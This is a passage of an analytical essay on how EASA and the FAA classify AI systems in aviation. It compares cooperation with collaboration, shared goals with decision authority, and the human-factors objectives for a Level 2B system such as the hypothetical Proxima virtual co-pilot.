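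The FAA therefore concludes that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. It also holds that AI can affect the crew's responsibilities but cannot be part of crew resource management, the practice by which crews communicate and share work. It says pilots have to understand that the system is not another human "with whom they can reason or negotiate". The FAA avoids speaking of trust in AI, while EASA writes that human-AI teaming, in the broad sense, implies the development of trust.

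A year later, the FAA extended the principle to all automation. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (September 2025) states that "Automation is a tool, not a person" and names "teaming" and "assistant" as terms to avoid. The agency sorts automation into four categories (assistive, supervised, alternative and autonomous) based on whether the automation can perform a task, whether the pilot must supervise it, and whether the pilot can also perform the task. None of the categories refers to goals. The speed control in EASA's descent example would probably be "supervised" in the FAA's scheme whether the arrangement was cooperation or collaboration.

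EASA and the FAA agree more on the underlying facts than their vocabulary suggests. EASA avoids crediting machines with situation awareness, and the FAA accepts that AI may have some control authority over flight functions. The FAA's warning about negotiation is harder to reconcile with EASA's approach, because EASA expects a collaborating system to negotiate and argue for its solutions. EASA could avoid the human-sounding word "negotiate" by describing the exchange as a comparison of plans through an interface, but a fluent system might still seem more like a person than it is.

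Calling the system a tool can also mislead. People usually expect a tool to do what they set it to do, but a Level 2B system may suggest a new strategy or propose taking over a task. A pilot who thinks of it as an elaborate autopilot could be as surprised by this as one who thinks of it as a colleague. Dillenbourg's test for calling programs "agents" was whether the metaphor helps designers or gives them false expectations, and the same test applies here. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), whose authors favour teaming, predicts that people will monitor the AI's outputs and temper them with their own judgement. Shneiderman could accept the same arrangement as a description of a tool.

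Other bodies have not settled on common terms. The FAA wrote in 2025 that aviation had no standardized terminology for automation. In slides from EASA's AI Days in July 2024, a task force of the agency's Scientific Committee compared EASA's levels with schemes for drones, air traffic management, cars, railways and medicine, including one from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The task force found that the schemes do not match easily and that comparing their terms can mislead, but it called EASA's separation of cooperation from collaboration "highly relevant".

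### Three readings of "shared goal"

EASA's words allow for three readings of "shared goal", and they ask different things of the machine.

On a thin reading, a goal is shared if the designer specified it in advance and organised both the pilot's and the system's tasks around it. This reading fits EASA's definition of a goal and answers Groom and Nass's objection, since it attributes no mind to the system. But it is too broad. Dillenbourg discusses robots that move at random and push pieces of wood until the pieces end up in one place. He denies that they collaborate, because they have no common goal and none acts to help another. If an engineer had specified "gather the wood" beforehand, the robots would share a goal on the thin reading without behaving any differently.

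On a behavioural reading, a system shares a goal only if it also keeps track of the goal and changes what it does when the goal is at risk, including when the problem is in the pilot's part of the work. Klein and colleagues set a similar requirement. The robots and the simple autothrottle do not meet this requirement, and an assessor can test whether a system does.

A full reading adds commitment in Bratman's sense. Nothing in EASA's definitions requires this, and it is doubtful whether an assessor could establish it.

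### A sick passenger and a fuel target

Suppose that an airliner is 400 nautical miles from its destination, and an AI-based system is managing speed and altitude to burn as little fuel as possible. A passenger falls seriously ill, and the captain wants to land early. At an economical 450 knots, the destination is about 53 minutes away. Speeding up to 480 knots would save only about three minutes. Another airport, 150 miles away, is 20 minutes off at the original speed. (These figures ignore wind and the time needed to slow down and descend.)

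On the thin reading, whether the captain and the system still share a goal depends on what the applicant wrote. If the documented goal is to reach the planned destination on minimum fuel, the captain has abandoned it, even though the captain's decision is sensible. If the goal is to complete the flight safely and efficiently, the two still share it, even if the system goes on saving fuel. In both cases, the captain cannot tell from the word "shared" what the system will do next.

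Under the behavioural reading, the system has to do more. Once it has the information that time now matters more than fuel, it should revise its plan. It could show that flying faster saves little time while diverting saves about half an hour, and propose the nearer airport. It might also warn that the runway there is too short, or that bad weather could force a second diversion for which there would not be enough fuel. The fuel warning would come from the same calculations that caused the original conflict with the captain. In Hoc's terms, this is useful interference, whereas a system that kept returning to its economical speed would produce harmful interference.

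The full reading of a shared goal would require the system to be committed, together with the captain, to landing early. Imagine two systems that give the same warnings and make the same proposals in every emergency, but only one has that commitment. Neither the captain during the flight nor an assessor testing them beforehand could tell them apart. The behavioural reading is therefore the most useful one for a regulator, whether or not machines can have intentions.

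A cooperating system could also handle the diversion. It serves the end user's own goal, which the captain has just changed, so the captain can enter the new airport and speed and let the system fly there. Taken literally, EASA's definition of cooperation fits this change more easily than its definition of collaboration, which ties both members to a goal fixed in advance. An applicant for Level 2B could avoid this problem by wording the goal broadly and stating that the welfare of the people on board comes before fuel. A collaborating system would then be most useful before the captain has chosen an airport, when it could compare the options while the captain is still talking to the cabin crew.

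## Decision authority, the test that sorts one arrangement from the other

EASA split Level 2 AI into 2A and 2B "based on the notion of authority" (Concept Paper Issue 02, section C.2.1.4). For each level, its classification table lists what the system does towards a high-level task and how much authority the end user has. Goals are a weak test of whether a system cooperates or collaborates, and EASA does not rely on them to assign AI levels.

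| AI level | Function of the system | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the gathering or analysis of information | Full |
| 1B | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A | Directed decision and automatic action | Full |
| 2B | Supervised automatic decision and action | Partial |
| 3A | Safeguarded automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Non-supervised automatic decision and action | Not applicable |

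Goals come in only indirectly, through the high-level tasks that contribute to them. EASA's definition of collaboration includes shared awareness and real-time reallocation, and its notes on the boundary between 2A and 2B add the capability to take over some authority on decisions. The phrase "common set of goals" appears in the notes only in a bracketed example about a virtual co-pilot.

EASA added authority to the scale later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) reproduces an earlier EASA table in which Level 2 was a single category of "overseen and overridable" automation, with no column for authority. A person can override both kinds of Level 2 system, so EASA needed another criterion to separate them.

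The agency has kept this criterion. It told Halldale that the draft rules in NPA 2025-07 classify AI systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. Proposed Issue 03 seems to do the same. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of that draft's opening chapters, distinguishes the levels by whether a person is directly involved, who makes the decision and how much authority the AI has. It still mentions whose goal the system serves when describing 2A and 2B, but doesn't use this to tell them apart.

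### Four functions that a machine can perform

The functions in EASA's table come from human-factors research. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, took a four-stage account of how people process information and matched each stage with a function that a machine can perform. The examples here are from air traffic control:

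- Information acquisition is sensing and registering data, such as the radar positions of two aircraft.
- Information analysis is drawing inferences from the data, such as that the two aircraft will pass too close to each other.
- Decision-making is choosing among alternatives, such as turning one aircraft instead of descending the other.
- Action implementation is carrying out the choice, such as sending the instruction to the crew.

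Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A conflict-detection tool, for example, might do all the analysis and leave the decision to the controller. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide what to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. EASA instead uses the model to classify systems whose designers have already made those choices.

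Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-step scale for decisions. At the fifth step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the sixth, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion, and at the seventh it acts and then informs the human. EASA instead followed a research project called HARVIS, which separated functions that automation supports from functions that it performs. EASA then graded the automatic functions by how much control the end user keeps.

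Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind, which are built on human information processing, may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. This matters less for EASA than for a designer who wants to predict performance, because a classification can be useful without predicting anything. But EASA's Level 2 still assumes that the end user can actively monitor the system, and a pilot who has watched it perform well for months may no longer do so.

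### Four grades of control

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other member's approval. It uses four terms to grade the end user's control over automatic functions.

Level 2A is graded "directed", which means that the end user has full authority and can actively monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision it makes and intervene in every action.

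In the "supervised" case, the end user also actively monitors the system and can intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions and carries out some actions in "relative independence" while both maintain shared situation awareness. The end user has partial authority, and the system is at Level 2B. EASA's wording differs from that for "directed" mainly by leaving out the ability to cross-check every decision.

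"Safeguarded" means that the end user oversees the whole operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it. EASA calls this limited authority and assigns it to Level 3A. The end user may return to partial or full authority, depending on events and on how the applicant has planned the operation.

"Non-supervised" means that no end user takes part, so nobody can override the system. This is Level 3B.

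EASA's definition of "supervised" requires both that the end user has only partial authority and that the system shares information about its picture of the situation. These conditions need not occur together. If a system took decisions without approval and shared nothing about its picture of the situation, its end user would have only partial authority, but the arrangement would not be supervised in EASA's full sense.

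### How an applicant finds the level

EASA expects applicants to classify their own systems and justify the result. It lists several considerations without putting them in a strict sequence, but they work best in this order:

1. Identify each end user and the high-level tasks that this person carries out in interaction with the system.
2. Leave out tasks that the person performs alone, and tasks that belong to subsystems without machine learning.
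3. Compare the system's functions and the end user's authority with the table.
4. If different parts of the system reach different levels, take the highest level that the system can reach with its full capability.
5. If there is still doubt, assume the higher level.

EASA's guidance for air traffic systems describes a tool that helps controllers space arriving aircraft. Its Level 1A functions are gathering weather and radar data and working out which separation applies to each pair of aircraft. It also predicts trajectories to support the controller's decisions, which is a Level 1B function, so the whole tool belongs at Level 1B.

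The resulting level is static and helps to determine which objectives the applicant must meet.

Starting from high-level tasks keeps the level down, while taking the highest level pushes it up. An applicant who wanted a lower level could therefore describe the high-level tasks broadly enough to cover a decision the pilot never sees, so an assessor has to check the task list before the level.

### From automatic landings to drone fleets

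EASA's example at the boundary between Levels 1B and 2A is an automatic landing. At the decision height, a set height above the runway, the crew must go around (climb away) unless they can see enough to land. In EASA's example, an AI-based system makes this choice. The system both decides and acts in the high-level task of landing the aircraft, so it does more than assist. The pilot monitors it and can go around even if the system has decided to land. EASA places the system at Level 2A.

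An assistant that configures the aircraft for approach, for example by extending the flaps and landing gear, is at Level 2A for a different reason. The pilot decides to configure the aircraft, and the system carries out the steps. EASA says Level 2A covers systems that automatically implement a course of action, even when the end user has made the decision.

A simpler tool described by EASA makes this boundary less clear. It recognises a radio frequency in a controller's message and suggests it to the pilot, who checks and accepts it. The pilot may then tune the radio by hand, or the tool may enter the frequency automatically. EASA puts the tool at Level 1B in both cases and says that automatic action at Level 1 is "not relevant" to the classification. But the approach assistant reaches Level 2A by doing much the same thing, acting automatically once the pilot has decided. The difference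 may be that entering a frequency is a single step, while configuring an aircraft takes several steps that the pilot has to monitor. EASA does not state that distinction explicitly, and an unsure applicant would have to assume Level 2A.

Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system is a borderline case between 2A and 2B. The system listens to the ground controller's taxi clearance, reads it back over the radio and plans a route, which the crew confirms before activating the system. It then operates the thrust, brakes and nosewheel steering. When its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an obstacle, the system stops, follows it or goes around it. The pilot who would otherwise steer the aircraft watches the system and can take over.

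Issue 02 classifies the system in its use case as Level 2A. The system is above Level 1 because it controls the aircraft. It performs a predefined task towards the crew's goal of taxiing safely to a particular place, and nobody reallocates tasks along the way. However, it sends the readback without a pilot's approval. Issue 02 acknowledges that this gives the crew only partial authority and fits the description of Level 2B, but argues that a system belongs at the level it "most closely aligns with", and that one or a few features of a higher level should not move it up.

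This reasoning conflicts with EASA's rules. If one function reaches Level 2B, the whole system should be classified at that level, under both the highest-level rule and the instruction to assume the higher level in case of doubt. The use case also interprets authority narrowly. It identifies only the readback as a problem, because that is the only step the crew cannot override. But the system also makes a decision that no pilot has individually approved when it steers around a baggage cart.

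Still, the result makes practical sense. Requiring a taxi system to negotiate and redivide tasks because it sends one routine message would add a lot of complexity for little benefit. Boeing could also avoid the problem by having a pilot press a button before each readback, which would restore the crew's full authority over the message. EASA and the applicant settle classifications case by case, so the use case shows how such a discussion might go but does not set a general rule.

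The virtual co-pilot, Proxima, is a much clearer case of Level 2B. In EASA's scenario, a single pilot is descending towards Frankfurt in an airliner when the autopilot fails. The pilot flies by hand, while Proxima can handle navigation, communication and the landing gear, and manage the failure. It can start a conversation with the pilot, talk to the controller and act on aircraft systems. EASA acknowledges that such a system partially reduces the pilot-in-command's authority for certain tasks.

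EASA justifies the level by citing the common goals and shared tasks of Proxima and the pilot, natural language, decisions that the pilot can override, some authority in decision-making, shared awareness and real-time reallocation. The system would still match the Level 2B row of the table without the common goals, but not without the authority, even if it had everything else on the list.

Proxima is also meant to detect when a pilot is incapacitated. If it could then complete the flight alone, nobody on board would be able to intervene, and the highest-level rule would apparently move the whole system to Level 3. EASA says only that Proxima adapts its level of support to the pilot's state.

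EASA's example of Level 3A is one person supervising a fleet of drones. The high-level task is running the fleet, and each drone decides and acts without anyone following its individual choices. The supervisor can terminate a drone's operation after an alert. With twenty drones, the supervisor would have an average of three seconds per minute for each, which is too little to check every decision. If the same person flew one of these drones and monitored it throughout, the arrangement could be at Level 2, even with identical software. The supervisor's authority also depends on the alert, because the supervisor may not know to intervene if the system fails to detect a problem.

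### When goals and authority give different answers

In most of these cases, the goal and the authority indicate the same level. But they can vary independently, and EASA's definitions do not clearly cover two of the possible combinations.

| | The end user keeps full authority | The system takes some decisions without approval |
|---|---|---|
| The end user's own goal | Approach assistant: Level 2A | Air traffic tool that sends some speed instructions by itself: unclear |
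| A shared goal | Diversion planner that waits for the captain's acceptance: unclear | Virtual co-pilot: Level 2B |

Suppose a captain and an AI diversion planner have a documented common goal of completing the flight safely. Each looks for an alternative airport, and they compare their choices. The system flies to the chosen airport only after the captain accepts it. This resembles EASA's definition of collaboration, but it is Level 2A in the table because the captain directs the decision and the system automates the action. If the captain also entered the new route and flew it, the planner would be at Level 1B, no matter how fully the two shared the goal.

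Level 2A fits better because EASA presents the table as the reference for classification. However, communication and shared awareness count for less at that level, and a planner that works with a busy captain to compare airports needs both, so an assessor would still have good reason to ask for evidence of them. If the planner could also trade tasks with the captain during the flight, the case for Level 2B would be stronger, and the rule about doubtful cases might decide the classification.

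In the other unclear case, a controller's goal is to keep aircraft apart, and a tool helps by sending them small speed changes over a data link. The tool does not ask first, but the controller can cancel the changes. The division of tasks is fixed. This is cooperation if judged by the goal, but the controller has only partial authority, which indicates Level 2B. The tool is also not fully "supervised", because it does not share its picture of the traffic.

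EASA's rules favour Level 2B here. The applicant would then have to add the missing capabilities, or have the controller approve each instruction and seek Level 2A. The auto-taxi use case supports the opposite answer if the unapproved decisions are only a small part of what the tool does. That argument might succeed for one type of routine message, but it would be hard to defend for a tool that resolved a third of all conflicts by itself.

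### Partial authority and the power to intervene

EASA says a "strong prerequisite" of Level 2 is that the end user can intervene in every decision or action of the system. But it gives the end user of a Level 2B system only partial authority. These statements are compatible if authority means approving what the system does and intervention means stopping it.

A system that plans to turn 20 degrees right to avoid a thunderstorm could wait for the pilot to accept the turn, announce the turn and begin it after ten seconds unless the pilot objects, or turn at once and report what it has done. These designs correspond to steps five, six and seven on the scale that Parasuraman and colleagues used. The pilot can cancel the turn in all three, but only the first requires the pilot's approval.

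A system that waits would fit Level 2A, and one that turns at once would fit Level 2B. The ten-second countdown is harder to place. The pilot has a chance to cross-check the decision, as "directed" requires, but the system does not need approval, so under EASA's definition it has some authority. A pilot who is talking to a controller might not notice the countdown, and the system would go ahead without a response.

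The automatic landing is a problem for this interpretation, because the system continues to the runway without the pilot's confirmation and EASA still places it at Level 2A. Perhaps the pilot approves the decision in advance by engaging the system for a task with known rules. But a pilot who switches on a virtual co-pilot such as Proxima also approves its later decisions in some sense. The difference is then one of degree, because engaging the landing system covers a choice between two outcomes, while switching on Proxima covers decisions the pilot could not list beforehand.

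EASA's definition of authority also fits its own table poorly. A pilot working with a Level 2B system does not need its approval for anything, so the definition would give the pilot full authority. The table's "partial" makes sense only if it means the pilot no longer makes or approves every decision. The partial release of authority that EASA associates with all of Level 2 is also hard to reconcile with full authority for the end user at Level 2A.

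How much control the pilot loses at Level 2B depends on whether the action can be reversed. If the system begins a gentle turn, the pilot can reverse it with little harm. Once the system sends a radio message, the pilot can correct it but not take it back, so the pilot has full control only by approving the message beforehand. EASA's table does not distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions, though the difference matters more to a pilot than the number of decisions the system makes.

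### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) opposes giving AI this kind of authority at all. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-making authority. Given how mature the technology is now, it cautioned against rules that regulators or companies could interpret as granting AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical contexts. EASA (2024) does describe Level 2 in similar terms, calling it an "advancement in the authority level of AI-based systems" on its web page for Issue 02.

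*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a December 2025 position paper by ECA and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, sets out what pilots would accept. An AI system should present options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and its level of confidence. The pilot chooses which option to take, if any, and initiates the action. Pilots must also be able to override any automation that acts on the AI's output.

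On EASA's scale, the pilots' position allows Level 1 and the part of Level 2A where systems carry out a pilot's decision rather than make their own. The approach assistant would probably be acceptable because the pilot starts it. The automatic landing system that makes its own choice at decision height would not be, and neither would Proxima. The auto-taxi system would at least need a pilot to approve the readback, and might also have to offer a choice of routes instead of a single plan.

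One reason the pilots' associations give is that an AI-based system may stop responding at the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or produce a made-up solution without warning the user. ECA's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport, valuable as an independent decision-maker when conditions are unpredictable. The joint paper adds that sharing decisions with a machine could blur liability and tempt people to protect themselves from blame rather than do what is best for the flight.

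The objection is stronger against AI in particular than against machines in general. ECA and IFALPA want an AI system to have no more authority than a normal aircraft system, but some conventional systems already have considerable authority. Collision avoidance commands take priority over a controller's instructions, and the flight controls of many modern airliners block inputs that would overstress the aircraft. The usual assurance methods work for these systems but are hard to apply to learned models, so the pilots' case depends largely on whether new methods can provide comparable confidence.

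EASA's statements in the same Halldale article amount to an indirect reply to ECA. The agency proposes to classify AI systems by how much authority they have rather than withhold authority from them. It would require stronger safeguards for the most critical uses and initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be. It would also prohibit safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. Explanations and human-centred design should ensure that operators understand a system's limits and can intervene safely.

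This reply addresses the danger of a bad decision more fully than the pilot's loss of authority over decisions. ECA wants the pilot to choose before the system acts, whereas EASA accepts that, for some decisions, the pilot may be able to intervene only after the system has chosen. The dispute may not reach airline cockpits soon. Andrew Mitchell of FTE Jerez says in the article that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

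## What a collaborating system must be able to do, and why the line falls there

In Issue 02, EASA expects a collaborating (Level 2B) system to be able to argue for a better plan, notice that the pilot is making a mistake and take over a task on request, and it sets out these abilities as objectives for the applicant to meet. Such a system also takes some decisions without the pilot's approval, but that alone would not require any of this. EASA separates collaboration from cooperation largely because of these abilities and the evidence an applicant would need for them.

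### Stated and inferred reasons

EASA says it split Level 2 based on its human-factors guidance, because the two arrangements need different kinds of interaction and therefore different capabilities. It also says it based the split on authority. EASA wanted the distinction to clarify the AI levels and support new means of compliance.

EASA says it has three general levels because the industry plans to deploy AI in stages, but it doesn't give that reason for dividing Level 2. Staging probably mattered there too. EASA wrote in 2024 that existing technology might be enough for Levels 1 and 2A, while Level 2B would probably need breakthroughs in communication and reasoning. Language models have since become much better at both, so existing technology is closer to what Level 2B requires than it was when EASA divided Level 2.

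For the certification of aircraft and equipment, EASA also expected Level 2A to have no impact on the regulatory framework, but Level 2B to need new guidance and possibly changes to the certification specifications. The rules on flight procedures and aircrew would also need revision. In the cockpit, the line between cooperation and collaboration therefore falls roughly where the existing rules are no longer sufficient. EASA does not give this as a reason for the split, and the reason would apply less well to air traffic control, where the agency says the current regulations leave room for all of Level 2.

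EASA doesn't directly say that requirements should grow with a system's authority, but this can be inferred from its approach. The agency adjusts its objectives according to the AI level and the criticality of the function, and it ranks the levels partly by authority. The growth in requirements is most explicit for explanations. At Level 1A, EASA asks for nothing beyond the existing rules on cockpit design. From Level 1B, the system has to explain its output well enough for the user to act on it, and at Level 2B the explanations also have to support negotiation.

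### A co-pilot on paper

EASA had no real collaborating system to test its objectives on. Most uses industry had proposed were at Level 1, and the agency found no compelling Level 2 example outside research. A task force of its Scientific Committee therefore invented Proxima, the virtual co-pilot. Proxima represents Level 2B at its "maximum potential", so a first product would probably do much less.

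In the Frankfurt scenario, the airliner is descending through 10,000 feet when the autopilot fails and the pilot has to start flying by hand. EASA chose this failure to keep the pilot busy. How much Proxima does depends on what it detects about the aircraft and the pilot. The air traffic controller is also an end user. Their job is the same as today, but they must know they are dealing with an AI-based system and should tell the pilot if the system seems to be malfunctioning.

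Proxima could receive information through speech, gestures and touchscreens. EASA also lists eye tracking, blink rate, grip strength, sweat, and brain and heart signals as possible ways to estimate the pilot's workload or fatigue.

The use case is unfinished. In it, Proxima monitors a "still functioning" autopilot after the autopilot has failed. One expected benefit is helping the pilot confirm a radio frequency when the audio is poor, which fits EASA's Level 1B frequency tool much better and may be left over from that example. More importantly, EASA describes and classifies Proxima but does not show how it would meet any of the human-factors objectives. The descent to Frankfurt is still a good setting for working out what those objectives would require.

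### Building and sharing a picture of the flight

A collaborating system first needs a situation representation (objective HF-01). EASA defines this as collecting and processing the state of the environment, the system and the end user to project what will happen in the near future. The definition closely follows Endsley's three parts of situation awareness. The applicant must show that the system can access the right data under every allocation pattern and for long enough to form an accurate picture. The system must also process the data as quickly as the user needs.

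The number of ways to divide the work between the pilot and the system can double with each added task. EASA groups Proxima's work into flying, navigating, communicating and managing systems. If either the pilot or Proxima could take each of the four areas, there would be 2⁴ = 16 patterns. With twenty tasks, there would be 2²⁰, or more than a million. An applicant could meet the data requirement by giving the system all the data that any task needs. But nobody could test the system's behaviour in a million patterns, so the applicant would have to limit which patterns are allowed or show that a sample represents the rest.

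The system should also reinforce the user's own situation awareness (HF-02). EASA reasons that a computer can monitor more parameters than a person can, so the user is likely to consult it. The applicant has to show that the system selects information that suits the phase of flight, the user's request or the task in progress, and presents it in a useful form. For example, Proxima might alert the pilot flying by hand that the airspeed is falling and leave out the cabin temperature. But a pilot who relies on Proxima for much of this awareness is less likely to notice when Proxima is wrong.

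Under the objective on shared situation awareness (HF-03), the person and the system exchange and interpret information to reach a common understanding. EASA wants the applicant to ensure that the shared picture "reflects that of the end user". It also wants the system to be able to modify its own picture when the user asks, but does not ask the user to do the same for the system.

EASA does not explain this asymmetry. It may follow from the user's continuing accountability, and it helps when the pilot has better information than the system. If a sensor fails and the pilot can see the runway, the system should accept the pilot's correction. But the pilot can also be wrong. The Asiana crew at San Francisco misunderstood what their automation was doing, and a system that had adopted their understanding would no longer have detected the discrepancy it needed to warn them about.

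A designer could avoid this by having the system keep its estimate of the aircraft's state separate from its estimate of what the pilot believes. If the pilot said that the landing gear was down while the sensors showed it was up, the system would record and report the disagreement. In its advice on reallocating tasks, EASA moves in this direction by saying that both members need to know about each other's level of situation awareness, but it does not distinguish a correction that adds information from one that contradicts reliable data.

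Estimating what a pilot believes is also difficult. EASA says Proxima will identify mismatches between its own information and the information on the pilot's displays. An eye tracker could show that the pilot looked at a display, but not that the pilot understood it.

### Arguing for a better plan

In complex but normal situations, a collaborating system should recognise a suboptimal strategy and argue for a better one (HF-05). EASA is concerned about cognitive tunnelling, in which a person under stress fixes on one solution and stops considering others. The applicant must show that the system monitors the user's actions, predicts their results, proposes at least one alternative and makes its reasons available. The user can accept or reject the proposal, and the system must be able to act on a rejection.

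Suppose the Frankfurt pilot has to descend from 10,000 to 4,000 feet within 15 nautical miles. By a common rule of thumb, an airliner needs about three miles for each 1,000 feet, or 18 miles for this descent. The pilot plans to extend the landing gear early to add drag. Proxima could instead propose asking the controller for five extra miles. That would give the pilot more time to fly by hand, but at 240 knots it would add 75 seconds to the flight.

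Whether this plan is better depends on how much the pilot's workload matters relative to time and distance. EASA lists all three as measures for comparing solutions, along with the time spent at the preferred altitude, but it does not say how to weigh them. The applicant would have to choose the weights, which would partly determine when Proxima interrupts the pilot.

The threshold for interrupting is also unclear. The objective refers to a suboptimal strategy, but EASA says in its advice on compliance that the system should propose an alternative whenever its solution differs from the user's. If Proxima followed that advice literally, it would interrupt even when the two plans were equally good. EASA also doesn't say how the system should act on a rejection. At a minimum, it should stop pursuing the rejected plan. It should probably also avoid repeating the proposal unless something has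 changed, because a busy pilot might otherwise accept it just to end the conversation.

A related objective (HF-08) requires the system to propose alternatives and support its positions, including when the person and the system have worked separately and then compare solutions. To comply, the system has to choose what information to use in its argument and which channel to present it through. EASA's guidance suggests that explanations include the factors the system considered, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data, but a pilot flying by hand might have time for only one of these.

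### Diagnosing failures and poor decisions

In an abnormal situation, such as a system failure or extreme weather, the system should identify the problem and tell the user its cause, a way to resolve it and the likely consequences (HF-06). It should also be able to act on the user's arguments. For example, if Proxima attributed a warning to a failed computer, the pilot might reply that a loose connector had caused the same warning on the previous flight.

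EASA's advice on this objective concentrates on the system's own failures. The system should determine whether it has stopped working, is producing inappropriate output or is relying on unreliable information. In EASA's example, an air traffic system that issues clearances by voice should recognise that its transmitter has failed. If the resolution is to withdraw the AI from service, it should warn the user about what will no longer be available. But in the Frankfurt scenario the autopilot fails, not Proxima, so Proxima would need to diagnose the aircraft more broadly than the advice describes.

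Inappropriate output is the hardest of these failures to detect, because a learned model can be wrong without any sign of a malfunction. Other objectives in Issue 02 require monitoring the system's inputs, outputs and confidence, which would catch some of these errors. EASA acknowledges that complex, abnormal situations involve a wide range of outcomes that developers may not be able to define in advance. An applicant therefore cannot show compliance just by testing every case on a list.

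When time is short, the system should also detect poor decisions by the user, raise an alert and help (HF-07). It might recognise time pressure from the phase of flight, the pace of the user's inputs or stress in the user's voice. It then has to predict the result of the decision, find a better option and present it early enough for the user to act. EASA says one can judge a decision only by the information the person had and the goals they had to balance. By that standard, a sensible decision can turn out badly, so the system again needs an estimate of what the user knows.

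False alarms could make this function hard to use. Suppose one time-critical decision in a thousand is poor, and the system detects 95% of the poor decisions but also flags 2% of the sound ones. Over 100,000 decisions, it would give 95 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones, so about one alert in 22 would be correct. Pilots might soon ignore it. These rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever poor decisions are rare. EASA sets no limit on false alerts.

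### Redividing the work and talking about it

A collaborating system must be able to change how tasks are allocated or accept a change to the allocation (HF-09). EASA foresees changes in flight and customisation by operators, so two airlines could fly the same aircraft with systems that behave differently. The applicant would presumably have to show that each permitted version works, and a pilot who changed airline might need retraining.

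Redividing tasks creates new opportunities for error. Under its objective on teamwork errors (HF-27), EASA wants the applicant to make clear to the user which pattern is in force and who holds each task. Otherwise the Frankfurt pilot might assume that Proxima will extend the landing gear when the pattern leaves that to the pilot. EASA also expects people to accept wrong AI output more often as systems move from Level 1B to 2A and from 2A to 2B. Yet one of its ethics objectives requires that a system carry "no risk" of creating over-reliance, which no applicant could realistically prove.

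Many of the remaining objectives apply only if the system uses a particular kind of interface. A system that uses natural speech must recognise and confirm the user's intention, follow the norms of turn-taking and make its limits known. EASA distinguishes misunderstanding, in which the listener does not grasp the literal meaning, from misinterpretation, in which the listener fills in unstated details wrongly. The applicant must show that the system can detect and resolve both, for example by repeating the message, asking a question or displaying the information.

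The system should also monitor how well the dialogue works. If natural speech performs poorly, EASA wants the system to be able to switch to procedural language, with fixed phrases like those of aviation radio. But it says elsewhere that procedural language is no alternative when noise or stress is the problem. Fixed phrases may reduce ambiguity, but they will not help much if the system cannot recognise the pilot's words. The system must therefore offer another channel, such as a screen, rather than simply being muted.

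When the system itself fails, EASA expects it to diagnose the failure, propose a solution and help the user implement it (HF-31 to HF-33). Some of the advice, such as giving users an expected timeline for repairs and channels for seeking support, seems better suited to office software than to a cockpit, because a pilot on final approach would have little use for either.

### How much of this applies at Level 2A

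EASA sorts its objectives into four groups by AI level: those for every level it covers, those from 1B upwards, those for 2A and 2B, and those for 2B alone. Every group includes Level 2B, so every objective that applies to a cooperating system also applies to a collaborating one.

| Requirements | AI levels addressed in EASA's text |
|---|---|
| Explanations suited to the user's task | From Level 1B upwards |
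| The nine objectives on teaming (HF-01 to HF-09) | Level 2B, with some advice on cross-checking for Level 2A |
| Preventing errors in teamwork (HF-27) | Levels 2A and 2B both appear in the advice |

In an introductory note to section C.4.2, EASA says that its nine objectives apply to systems supporting collaboration. It wrote them for a "holistic support system", whereas it expects cooperating systems to be about as complex as Level 1 systems. But in its advice on errors in teamwork, EASA asks applicants to show that the system's situation representation matches the user's situation awareness for both cooperating (2A) and collaborating (2B) systems. A cooperating system therefore apparently needs some representation of the situation too, even though it does not have to share one.

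### Would authority alone select the same requirements?

Two systems can help test EASA's rationale because their goals and their authority point to different AI levels. One is the air traffic tool that sends some speed instructions by itself, and the other is the diversion planner that waits for the captain's acceptance. The table shows which abilities each would need to work safely, whatever its formal AI level.

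| Ability | Air traffic tool with some authority | Diversion planner without authority |
|---|---|---|
| Situation representation | Yes | Yes |
| Shared situation awareness | Limited: the controller has to see what it is doing and why | Yes |
| Arguing for a better plan | No | Yes |
| Diagnosing its own failures | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting poor decisions by the user | No | Useful |
| Redividing tasks | No | No |

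A system with authority to act needs an accurate picture of the situation, visible actions and a way to detect its own failures. It also needs to argue and compare plans if it and the person depend closely on each other's thinking, which can happen even when the person makes every decision. Authority alone therefore does not account for all of these requirements. EASA's Level 2B combines authority with this close dependence.

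Combining the two properties in a single level is convenient when a system has both, as Proxima does. It is also easier to administer than negotiating each ability separately. However, it could subject the air traffic tool to requirements that add complexity without making it safer, and leave out some that the planner needs.

EASA could reduce this mismatch by making its objectives conditional on what a system does, as it already does for speech, where the objectives begin "If spoken natural language is used". It could require negotiation only if the system and the user develop competing plans, and reallocation only if tasks can pass between them. AI levels would still indicate the general amount of scrutiny, but the system's functions would determine the detailed requirements.

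EASA's present approach is somewhat circular. It defines Level 2B partly by the ability to share awareness and redivide tasks, and then requires Level 2B systems to have these abilities. A system that lacks them may therefore fall outside Level 2B rather than fail its requirements. The requirements add to the definition only when another rule, such as the instruction to assume the higher level in case of doubt, places such a system in Level 2B anyway.

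### Whether an assessor can test shared awareness and negotiation

EASA suggests user trials to check that the system's picture of the situation matches the user's. Researchers often measure a pilot's situation awareness by freezing a simulation, hiding the displays and asking the pilot questions about the flight. An assessor could extract answers to the same questions from the system and compare both sets with the actual state of the simulated flight.

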